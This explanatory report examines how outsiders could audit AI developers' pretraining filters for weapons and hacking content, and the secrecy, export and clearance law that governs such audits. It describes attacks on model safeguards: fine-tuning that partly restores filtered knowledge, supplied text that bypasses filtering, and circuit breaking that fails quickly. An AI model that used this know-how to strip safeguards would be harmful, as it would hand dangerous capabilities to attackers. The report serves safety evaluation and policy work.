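# Security clearances and information-hazard handling for auditors of weapons-relevant training data

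## What is there to audit when a developer says it filtered out weapons content?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word across hundreds of billions of words or more. Most of that text comes from the web, and a small part of it could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or break into other people's computers. Pretraining data filtering removes such documents before training begins so that the model does not learn from them. Several AI developers report doing this, usually in a sentence or two.

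Outsiders have difficulty checking the claim because the evidence can itself be dangerous. The documents the filter removed, the word list it used to find them, and the documents it missed may each carry an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Secrecy law may also cover some of the material, and anyone who reads that material may need a security clearance, which is a government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. Who may examine the evidence depends on what evidence there is, which depends on how the filter works.

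### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of such a filter. The team came from EleutherAI, a research group; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models; and the University of Oxford. The filter targeted "proxy" knowledge in biology, meaning facts closely related to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous themselves. EleutherAI's blog post on the paper explains that this choice let the team be fairly open about its data. A public multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio measures proxy knowledge, and its makers also supply 24,453 scientific papers on the sensitive topics and 66,360 on general biology to go with it.

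The filter begins with a word list. The team had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the sensitive papers, then asked it whether each term, taken alone, related to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. A plain text search, which takes almost no compute, then flags every document that contains two or more of these terms. More than nine in ten documents pass this step and are not checked again.

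Flagged documents can go on to a classifier, a small language model that scores how closely a text resembles labelled examples of the sensitive kind. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores a long document in chunks, and the filter drops the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold the developer chooses. A developer could truthfully say "we filtered the data with a classifier" at either of two thresholds they report, but the two-stage filter removed 4.96% of the documents in the last portion of the training text at 0.0105 and only 2.02% at 0.5.

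Filtering splits the text into the retained corpus, on which the developer trains the model, and the removed set, which the developer may not have kept. The filter specification consists of the word list, the classifier, its labelled examples and its threshold. Some hazardous documents will get through into the retained corpus, and these are the filter's misses.

The last check is to retrain the model and test its capabilities. Measuring a filter's effect requires training two models that differ only in their data and asking both the same questions. *Deep Ignorance* did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One run took about five days on 128 high-end processors. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing bill, so cost is no excuse for skipping it. Cost is a stronger objection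 to training a second, unfiltered model just for comparison, at least for the largest models, which now have trillions of parameters.

### What filtering achieved in *Deep Ignorance*

The team compared two main filters. The strong filter used only the word list and removed every document it flagged. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining (about 34.5 million of 410 million) and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared.

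WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. Three other language models could all answer the same 405 questions from the options alone, so the researchers removed those and kept the remaining 868. They also ran a "cloze" version, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers check which answer it rates as the most likely continuation.

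| Training data | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, cloze | General knowledge (MMLU test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |

On the cloze version, both filtered models scored at about chance. On multiple choice, they kept a fair part of their score, and the strong filter, which removed more, did slightly worse than the weak one. General knowledge barely changed, even though the filters removed about a twelfth of all documents.

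Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can train these models further (fine-tuning), and earlier work found that a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the sensitive papers themselves, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Scores rose, but the filtered models stayed below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that disrupts how a trained model internally processes a topic, failed quickly, even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles.

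The paper says that filtering makes this attack harder but not impossible. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run many thousands. But the paper argues that an attacker would lack good data. WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and truly hazardous text should be harder still to assemble. This seems right, and it creates a problem for auditing. A developer's removed set is roughly this kind of collection, already gathered and sorted, though full of irrelevant documents. An audit that let copies out would give attackers the data that the safeguard relies on them not having.

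Filtering did nothing, or nearly nothing, against information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. A model that can search the web almost always has access to supplied text of this kind. Circuit breaking did help here, and combining it with filtering covered more attacks than either method alone, but no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text at once. An auditor who confirms that a filter worked has therefore confirmed something about what the model holds in its parameters, but not how much a determined person could do with that model and a search engine.

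The results may also not generalize, because the models were small and weak by the standards of their time and every measurement used harmless proxies. The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but fails for tendencies such as toxic speech, since other groups had trained models on text cleaned of toxic content and sometimes found them easier to provoke into toxic speech. A developer's claim to have removed "harmful content" can cover both, but the evidence that filtering works is good only for precise knowledge.

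The team released its models, code and training mixtures. It also printed a random sample of 100 terms from the word list and two removed documents from each of six sources. It withheld the full set of removed documents, citing an abundance of caution. The underlying web text is public and the paper describes the filtering method, so someone patient could rebuild much of that set. Withholding it therefore does more to set a precedent than to prevent access.

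### Anthropic's experiment and the meaning of "33%"

The AI company Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information on all four kinds of CBRN weapon. They had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones, which they used to compare six ways of scoring text. These ranged from a search for sensitive names to a large model with written instructions on what to flag.

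The large model did best on the invented documents, with an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines how many harmful documents a classifier catches with how few harmless ones it flags, 1 being perfect). A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run over the whole corpus. But in pretraining, when the researchers added the large model as a second check on the small one's verdicts, the filter stopped working, and scores on dangerous knowledge went up slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented ones. This is perhaps the most useful finding in the post for an auditor, because a developer may offer a classifier's test score as proof that its filter works, and Anthropic's own researchers were misled by that kind of score.

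Using the small classifier alone, with a threshold of 0.939, Chen and colleagues cut a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, and they describe this as a 33% reduction. Read quickly, that looks like a mistake. The fall is 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of the original score. But the questions have four options each, so a model that knows nothing scores 25%, a baseline that the post states outright. Only the part of the score above 25% reflects knowledge:

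- without the filter, 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- with the filter, 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67, so two thirds of the measured knowledge remains and one third is gone

This is a reasonable way to count, but it makes a small difference sound large and magnifies the noise. The unfiltered model had not learned much of the subject to begin with. Each score has a margin of error of ±0.4 points, and if the two errors are independent, the 33% figure has a margin of five or six percentage points either way.

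By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about half of the above-chance score on multiple choice and about 84% on the cloze version. The models and questions differ from those in the previous example, so these figures do not rank the two filters. They do show that changing the test format can shift the result by about thirty percentage points for the same filter.

Chen and colleagues do not report what share of documents their filter removed. They checked some flagged documents by hand and found that these matched what they had meant to remove. This tests for false alarms, but they describe no similar check of the documents the filter let through. They leave resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

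Anthropic has since become less optimistic about filtering. In 2026 a member of its safeguards staff wrote on X that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had made relatively little difference to what models could do in those fields, and that broader filtering had given mixed results. The staff member added that effective filtering would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists, and that models able to do their own research online would get around it anyway. The company preferred classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The post included no figures or description of the filter, so it is hard to tell whether filtering in general failed or only one version of it. The account is still somewhat credible, because companies seldom have a motive to invent disappointing results.

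A later post, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The post describes an alternative: training steers sensitive knowledge into separate modules, which the developer can later delete or leave in place for a vetted laboratory. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic has not used the method in its Claude models. If a developer adopted it, there would be no removed set, because the sensitive documents would stay in the training text, individually labeled.

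### What developers disclose

By the time O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data. According to the paper, none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed or how they judged the results.

OpenAI's statement about the open-weight model it released in August 2025 is typical. The model card (the document that accompanies a release) had one sentence on the subject, which Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reproduces. It said OpenAI had filtered the data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by "reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o", an earlier model. From this, a reader learns that a filter exists, covers CBRN topics, and is at least one model generation old. A *Deep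 Ignorance* co-author complained to Fortune that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "don't really tell you anything". EleutherAI attributes the silence to competition and fear of copyright lawsuits. The fear of lawsuits would remain even if the auditor were trustworthy, since anyone who inspects a training corpus for weapons content also sees whose books are in it.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI went further by giving numbers when it released its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from training to avoid advancing what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. This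 is a better kind of evidence than OpenAI's sentence because Moonshot compared two versions of the same model, but the effect it shows is modest. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the released version kept about five sixths of the uncut version's improvement.

It is unclear whether Moonshot AI filtered any pretraining data. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters story, the company removed the data from "the training corpus" and from its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises by trial and error. But Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which means the company took a finished model and trained it further. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was already in its parameters, and Moonshot most likely removed data only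 from the later training. An auditor would first have to ask which corpus the company meant.

None of these accounts mentions an outsider who has inspected a developer's filter or the documents it removed. Outsiders do test the finished model. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes for AI testing measured how well Kimi K3 could hack, about three months before Moonshot announced its cuts to the successor. Such a test measures what a model can do but cannot explain the result. A low score may come from a good filter, a model that is weak overall, or later training that suppressed the ability but could be undone. Telling these apart requires either inspecting the data or testing an otherwise identical model trained without the filter, which only the developer could supply.

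### What each part of the evidence can prove

The retained corpus is the most direct evidence because the model learned from it. An auditor can search it for a known hazardous document, but a clean result shows only that the document is absent in that wording, not that the corpus contains nothing equivalent. In the *Deep Ignorance* case, the retained corpus had about 375 million documents from the main stage alone, too many to read. An auditor also can't tell from the corpus whether the developer filtered anything, because a missing document may never have been in the collection. The inspection is worthless if the developer trained the model on different files from the ones it shows the auditor.

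The removed set proves that a filter ran, and an auditor can use it to see what the filter caught and check for careless over-removal. Random draws from the weak filter's removals in *Deep Ignorance* include an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. When the team tried the word list on a labelled mixture that included web pages, only 44% of what it flagged was the kind of content it was meant to catch. The share across the whole corpus must be lower, because sensitive documents are much rarer there. An auditor therefore finds mostly harmless text with the dangerous material scattered through it. The size of the removed set is weak evidence of safety, and even a set full of alarming material doesn't show how much more the filter missed.

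The form of the removed set may change too. *Deep Ignorance* removes whole documents, while *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing single tokens, an approach that gets more effective as models grow. A token-level filter removes fragments that an auditor could hardly judge without the surrounding text.

The filter specification tells an auditor what the developer was trying to remove. Gaps in scope show up here first, such as a word list with no chemistry terms, a threshold so high that hardly anything crosses it, or a classifier trained only on English. *Deep Ignorance* used an English-only classifier and suggests this is why it had trouble with translation exercises. The specification cannot prove that the filter worked, as Anthropic's experience with its best-scoring classifier shows. Anyone who has both the specification and the original text can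 apply the filter and reproduce the removed set. Since much of the original text is on the open web, sharing the specification comes close to sharing the removed documents.

The hazardous documents that the filter missed bear most directly on the developer's claim, and they are the hardest to find. A single serious miss disproves a claim of complete removal. To show that misses are rare, an auditor needs to estimate how many there are, which requires a way of finding them that does not depend on the filter.

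*Deep Ignorance* shows how easily that estimate goes wrong. Its word list caught 98% of the sensitive documents in a labelled test set, and the paper concludes that the filter probably removed the vast majority of such documents. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the sensitive test documents were papers from the same collection that had produced the word list, or machine-written variations on them. The web pages in the test came from a pool that the word list had already flagged, so it could hardly miss them. Adding roughly a thousand sensitive web pages to the test raises the catch rate from 98.02% to 98.21%, which is exactly what happens if the list catches every one. Nobody measured how many sensitive pages the list missed in the other 375 million documents.

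That gap does little harm for proxy biology, but for real weapons content an auditor would have to close it by sampling what the filter let through and having someone competent judge the samples. The findings will be a short list of dangerous texts that the developer's filter missed, most of them probably still on the open web.

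## Which of this material does the law restrict, and to whom?

US law restricts very little of this material. A web page about pathogens, nerve agents or software flaws does not become secret because it is dangerous, and an auditor needs no permission to read it. Information about nuclear weapons is the main exception. The rules also depend on the auditor. A foreign national may need a licence to read material that an American colleague can read freely, and someone with a security clearance may not be allowed to discuss material that anyone else could.

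Most U.S. government secrets are classified because an official decided to classify them. Executive Order 13526, the president's general order on classification, allows this only for information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. Text that a developer scraped from the web rarely meets that condition unless it includes leaked government information.

### Nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, points out that information fitting this definition is Restricted Data from the moment someone produces it, without any official act, which is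 why lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". Quist also notes that the government need not own the information or have paid for it, so a private person could produce Restricted Data at home and have no right to keep the notes. The Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data, but it does forbid passing it to people without authority to receive it, and that authority requires a clearance.

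Read literally, this would restrict a good part of any physics library, but the Energy Department has declassified a great deal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* presumes that basic science, most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of how nuclear materials are made are unclassified. It presumes that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are classified. An official judging new information must consider whether it is already so widely known that classifying it would damage the classification system's credibility, and may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to. An auditor can therefore treat most of the nuclear text in a web corpus as ordinary reading.

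A leak does not automatically declassify anything, so a page can sit on an open website, enter a training corpus, and still be Restricted Data. The rules forbid anyone with access to Restricted Data to confirm that such a page is classified or accurate, or to add to it, because an expert's comment would reveal where the real secret is. If an auditor brings in a cleared weapons designer to judge what a nuclear filter missed, the designer may recognise a page as correct but be unable to tell the developer. An uncleared physicist could give an opinion freely, but would be more likely to be wrong.

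Under the same regulations, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can classify privately generated information. The decision must be in writing, and the department must then announce it in the Federal Register. This is hard to reconcile with "born secret", because if information is classified from the moment it is created, the Secretary should have nothing to decide. Quist finds the same tension elsewhere in the rules and doubts that the Act gives officials such discretion.

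Officials have rarely used the power. Quist dates the first determination under this rule to June 2001, when the Secretary classified parts of a privately developed laser method for enriching uranium. Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, first called that case unique, then issued a correction because current and former officials remembered another private laser process and some early-1970s laser fusion work. All of these were new inventions rather than collections of material that other people had already published.

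### The *Progressive* case

The government has gone to court over Restricted Data against an unwilling private party only once. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on interviews with scientists and officials and on publicly available material. The government sued, arguing that it could classify even public information if combining the pieces would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, granted a preliminary injunction against the technical parts of the article.

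This ruling rests on a finding that the article contained concepts missing from the public literature, as the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn in an affidavit. It did not hold that someone can make a secret out of public facts, although people often remember it that way. The judge added that, even where the facts were public, Morland had needed expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant, and that the resulting article might help a medium-sized country avoid some blind alleys. That remark should worry an auditor, whose job is largely to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. But it was a supporting consideration, and the injunction could have stood without it.

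The defendants returned to court in June after discovering that two government weapons reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years because of a declassification mistake. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed what the government called the essential secret. Warren (1979), in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* opinion, refused to lift the injunction, holding that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain and that recent press articles touching on the same ideas were too vague and speculative to count. On this reasoning, a page that anyone can download may still not be legally public.

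It is hard to say how much weight the case can bear, because it was one trial judge's preliminary ruling and no other court has to follow it. The government gave up after other publications printed the information, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit disposed of the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) with a single word, "dismissed". The magazine ran the article that November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The case does show what the government is willing to argue, and that a judge once accepted enough of that argument to rule in its favor.

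### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson apply this law to language models. They argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, and they see "a high chance" of liability even when the model pieced the instructions together from public sources. They suggest that if people can retrieve the information from an open-weight model, the model or the parameters responsible might be born secret. With a closed model, perhaps only the answers would be, because the developer can block dangerous ones.

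The statute supports this argument, because its definition uses the words "all data" and makes no exception for data derived from public sources. The Energy Department's rules also allow officials to classify two harmless facts that combine into a classified statement. John Aristotle Phillips is a human precedent. As a Princeton undergraduate in 1976, he designed a bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work, according to Zhang and Henderson. They expected the risk to grow as models approached the ability of physics undergraduates like Phillips, which the best models have long since passed.

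Still, "a high chance" seems too strong. In *The Progressive*, Zhang and Henderson's main case, the court found something in the article that the public literature lacked. The rule that only the Secretary can classify private information is another obstacle, at least if "privately generated" covers what a company's model writes. The criminal provisions also require an intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. Zhang and Henderson reply that Judge Warren more or less inferred this state of mind from the harmfulness of the article, and that developers who have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models have made the inference easier. This is a fair reply, but it helps only after someone has established that the model's answer was Restricted Data.

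The case for calling a model's answer Restricted Data is weak if the model merely rearranges published pages, but strong if it supplies a step that no public source contains, since the answer then resembles Morland's article. Only a cleared specialist can reliably tell which has happened.

In an audit, questioning the model about weapons carries more risk than reading the retained corpus. The corpus contains what others have already published, but the model may produce something new, which the auditor then possesses. The Code of Federal Regulations requires anyone who generates or possesses material that potentially contains Restricted Data to have the Energy Department review it before making it public.

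### Biology

Nothing comparable exists for biology. The Federal Select Agent Program governs which laboratories may possess the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. As Judd (2026) notes in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, it does not govern access to their genetic sequences, and anyone can download many of them from GenBank, the US government's public sequence database. Britain's equivalent, Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, likewise concerns who holds listed pathogens and how they secure them. Judd proposes that the government put the riskiest data behind tiers of access.

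US policy on dual-use research (well-intentioned work that others could misuse) applies mainly to research with federal funding. Institutions that take the money must review certain experiments on dangerous pathogens and plan how to communicate the results. The White House ordered a rewrite of the policy in May 2025. The policy in place before that order applied to the people doing the experiments, and gave nobody the power to make a published paper secret or to stop a private auditor from reading one.

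One federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), applies to information about chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It forbids teaching or distributing instructions for weapons of mass destruction, but only if the person intends them to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient does. A good-faith audit would not meet either condition. Wider secrecy would need new legislation. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of how the United States could constrain dangerous AI, offers the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for such legislation.

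### Chemistry

Chemistry had its own protected category, which covered the security of facilities more than instructions for making chemicals. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme that began in 2007, required high-risk plants to assess their weaknesses and file security plans. Those documents were Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, and only people with training and a need to know (a task that required the document) could see them. A filter aimed at chemical weapons might well remove a leaked security plan.

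Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. *Reporting Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) Incidents*, a web page from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that ran the programme, states that the agency cannot enforce the regulations. GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the programme in the past tense, and Chemical Facility Security News (2026) quotes a reference to its "sunsetting" in the administration's proposed 2026 budget. It is less clear whether the duty to protect old documents survived. A contract signed while the programme ran might still bind someone, and the weak points in a plant's fence remain after the law lapses. An auditor who finds a plant's security plan would do best to treat it as protected, without counting on the law to require this. Comparable documents about nuclear plants have firmer protection because Congress wrote it into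 the Atomic Energy Act.

Published chemistry is otherwise as free to read as published biology, including the parts a filter is most anxious to remove.

### Cyber

A cyber filter mostly removes published information about security flaws, often listed in official catalogues so that defenders can fix them. US law does not restrict reading this information, but using it to break into someone's computer is a crime, wherever it came from.

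An auditor is more likely to encounter undisclosed software flaws by testing the model than by reading text from the open web, since recent models can find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks on them. No general US statute makes it a crime to know about such a flaw. Contracts with software makers may require confidentiality, and export rules cover some unpublished technology for intrusion software, with exceptions for reporting flaws to people who can fix them.

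Leaking a classified hacking tool does not declassify it. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted tools that researchers widely attribute to the US National Security Agency, and copies spread across the web. An uncleared auditor who finds a copy has signed no agreement to protect it, but the Espionage Act can apply to anyone who wilfully passes on national defence information, so sending the file to a colleague for a second opinion would be unwise.

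Secrecy may cover the standard for judging a model as well as the evidence. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities (America First Policy Institute, *Under the Radar*, 2026). An auditor without a clearance could examine a developer's entire cyber filter and still be unable to compare the resulting model with the government's standard.

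### Auditors who are foreign nationals

Export law is likely to complicate more audits than secrecy law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations, which treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines release broadly enough to include a conversation or a look at a screen. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", a category that includes many refugees.

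The regulations exclude published information, so this restriction doesn't apply to the whole corpus. If it did, it would cripple an international audit team. *Published*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes unclassified technology and software once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on an open website is enough. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for machine-ready files for making guns. A French auditor in California may therefore read nearly everything the developer took from the open web, however alarming it is.

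Sorting the documents does not obviously change this, since a page the filter removes is still published. The exclusion does not cover what the developer and the auditor add, such as labelled examples an expert wrote to train the classifier, or audit notes that correct errors in a public procedure. The regulations apply to these additions only if they are "technology", which roughly means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. A list of search terms probably doesn't qualify, but the expert's corrections could well do so, and a team with foreign members should ask an export lawyer before circulating them.

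Other departments have their own rules. The Energy Department controls technology for producing special nuclear material, and the State Department controls technical data about arms. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the State Department's definition of an export also includes showing such data to a foreign person in the United States.

US export law can also affect audit teams based abroad. If a British organisation lawfully receives controlled technology and shows it to an employee from a third country, US law may treat that as a second export. BIS rules make exceptions, including one for employees who hold a security clearance from the organisation's own government. A British clearance can therefore make it easier to share the technology with such an employee, even when nothing in the audit is classified.

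On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used these powers to tell Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this requirement as novel in two ways. Commerce had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology, and three BIS opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 had led the industry to believe that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

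The Commerce Department quickly withdrew the requirement in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that lifted it on Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June the department dropped the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports.

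An audit in progress during those 18 days would have lost access to the finished model and might have lost some of its team. Contractors would have faced the same risk as employees. Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that their use of a controlled model, even indirectly through company systems, can be a deemed export. The order might not have covered an unfiltered version of the model that the developer had trained for comparison, because it named two products, and the America First Policy Institute complains that unreleased models fell outside it.

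### Britain and the European Union

British law is stricter about possession. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, possess or view online information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. This applies even if the information is already public. Since 2019 the Act has named academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses, and it allows others. A properly documented audit ought to qualify, but an auditor with a removed set on a laptop in London would have to rely on this defence, whereas an auditor in California would not need it.

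British law on nuclear secrets is narrower. It has no general "born secret" rule, though the 2001 Act bars disclosures that could prejudice the security of nuclear sites and lets ministers prohibit the disclosure of uranium enrichment technology. In the EU, member states mostly set their own secrecy laws. The EU's dual-use export regulation covers technology that leaves the bloc and exempts information in the public domain. It has no general counterpart to the deemed-export rule, so a team of mixed nationalities reading unpublished material together in Paris faces fewer export restrictions than the same team in San Francisco.

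### Can a collection be secret when its pages are not?

Under the Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a large number of unclassified pieces may together merit classification because of their "selection, arrangement, or completeness". Officials call this classification by compilation. Nobody marks such a collection paragraph by paragraph, so a reader cannot tell from its markings which pages would be harmless alone.

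The set of nuclear documents that a filter removes may be fairly complete, but its selection is crude, as the harmless pages among the *Deep Ignorance* removals show. The list of pages the filter missed is a better candidate for restriction, although it may be thousands of times shorter. Someone competent chose every entry, which tells the reader that these pages, among millions, are worth attention. Judge Warren noticed Morland's skill at this kind of selection. Deleting the text and keeping only the web addresses would not help much, because the value comes from the selection, which the addresses preserve.

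The government would not necessarily classify such a list. If a private auditor drew it up, the Secretary of Energy would presumably have to make the decision personally, and neither Quist nor Secrecy News describes a case in which officials classified a private collection of public text. But when an agency asks the department's classification office to review nuclear-related information whose status is uncertain, everyone must protect it as at least Secret until the office decides. The office has up to 90 days to decide on new information, so an auditor working with an agency could lose the use of the list for three months before any final decision.

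Outside the nuclear field, the legal restrictions depend on who commissioned the audit. Executive Order 13526 allows classification by compilation when a collection reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and that connection meets the usual standard for secrecy. The order applies only to information the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so it does not cover a private auditor's list of dangerous biology papers. If a US agency or its contractor wrote the same list, an official could classify it. An official might want to because, according to Judd, combining records that are individually low-risk can open up ways to reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics that no single database offers. A developer that invites a government institute to check its biology filter may therefore not be allowed to read all of the results.

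The table gives the position in US law, with each entry marked as settled law or as an inference from it.

| Domain | What is restricted | Who may see it | Consequence for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: existing secrets | Restricted Data, even after a leak (settled) | People with a clearance and a need to know (settled) | A cleared expert cannot confirm that a suspect page is genuine (settled) |
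| Nuclear: model answers | Answers that add a step missing from public sources (inference) | The same people, if the answer is Restricted Data (inference) | Questioning the model is riskier than reading the corpus (inference) |
| Biology | Possession of listed organisms and toxins, not published text (settled) | Anyone may read published papers and sequences (settled) | No clearance needed to read the removed set or the misses (settled) |
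| Chemistry | Plant security files; the programme behind them lapsed in 2023 (settled), and any remaining duty is uncertain (inference) | Formerly, trained people with a need to know (settled) | Treat a leaked plan as protected anyway (inference) |
| Cyber: published flaws | Nothing, for reading (settled) | Anyone (settled) | Free to inspect (settled) |
| Cyber: undisclosed flaws | Export of some unpublished intrusion technology (settled) | Depends on contracts and nationality (inference) | Most likely to arise when testing the model (inference) |
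| Cyber: classified tools | The tools, even after a leak (settled) | People with a clearance and a need to know (settled) | Stop, and do not pass copies on (inference) |
| Any domain: unpublished controlled technology | Release to foreign persons where a licence is required (settled) | US citizens, permanent residents, protected individuals and licensed foreigners (settled) | Expert notes and labelled examples may need an export check (inference) |
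| Nuclear: removed set or list of misses | Possibly the whole collection, by compilation (inference) | Cleared people, once an official classifies it (settled) | The list of misses is likelier to qualify than the removed set (inference) |
| Other domains: removed set or list of misses | Only collections that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls (settled) | Cleared people, once an official classifies it (settled) | A government audit may end in findings the developer cannot read (inference) |

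## What does a security clearance add to an audit, and what does it cost?

A clearance lets an auditor read classified government information, but the auditor still needs the developer's permission to see the developer's data. A clearance is irrelevant to most biological, chemical and cyber text, which anyone may read. A cleared reviewer is useful when judging a document requires classified knowledge, which happens most often with nuclear weapons.

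### How a private auditor gets cleared in the United States

An audit organisation cannot apply for its own clearance. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020), the federal rules for companies that handle classified information, requires sponsorship by a government agency or an already cleared contractor, for work that needs access to classified information. If a developer hires an auditor to check its filter, no agency is involved and there is nothing to sponsor. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a job board's blog, lists the lack of a genuine need for classified access among the government's main reasons for rejecting sponsorship requests.

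With a sponsor, the organisation can seek a facility clearance, which applies to the organisation rather than its building. The organisation must be formed under US law and located in the United States. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all hold personal clearances, and the last two must be US citizens. Storing classified papers requires separate approval, which an auditor can avoid needing by reading them at a government site.

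The government also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence strong enough that clearing the organisation would go against the national interest. A foreign-owned company can sometimes pass by handing control of the classified work to cleared Americans. The paperwork is heavy even for American firms. In the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), an industry representative complains that one question on the form, about agreements with foreign persons, takes months of internal coordination to answer. She also objects that the government assesses universities as if they were companies. Both complaints matter because an auditor could plausibly be a university group or a charity with foreign donors.

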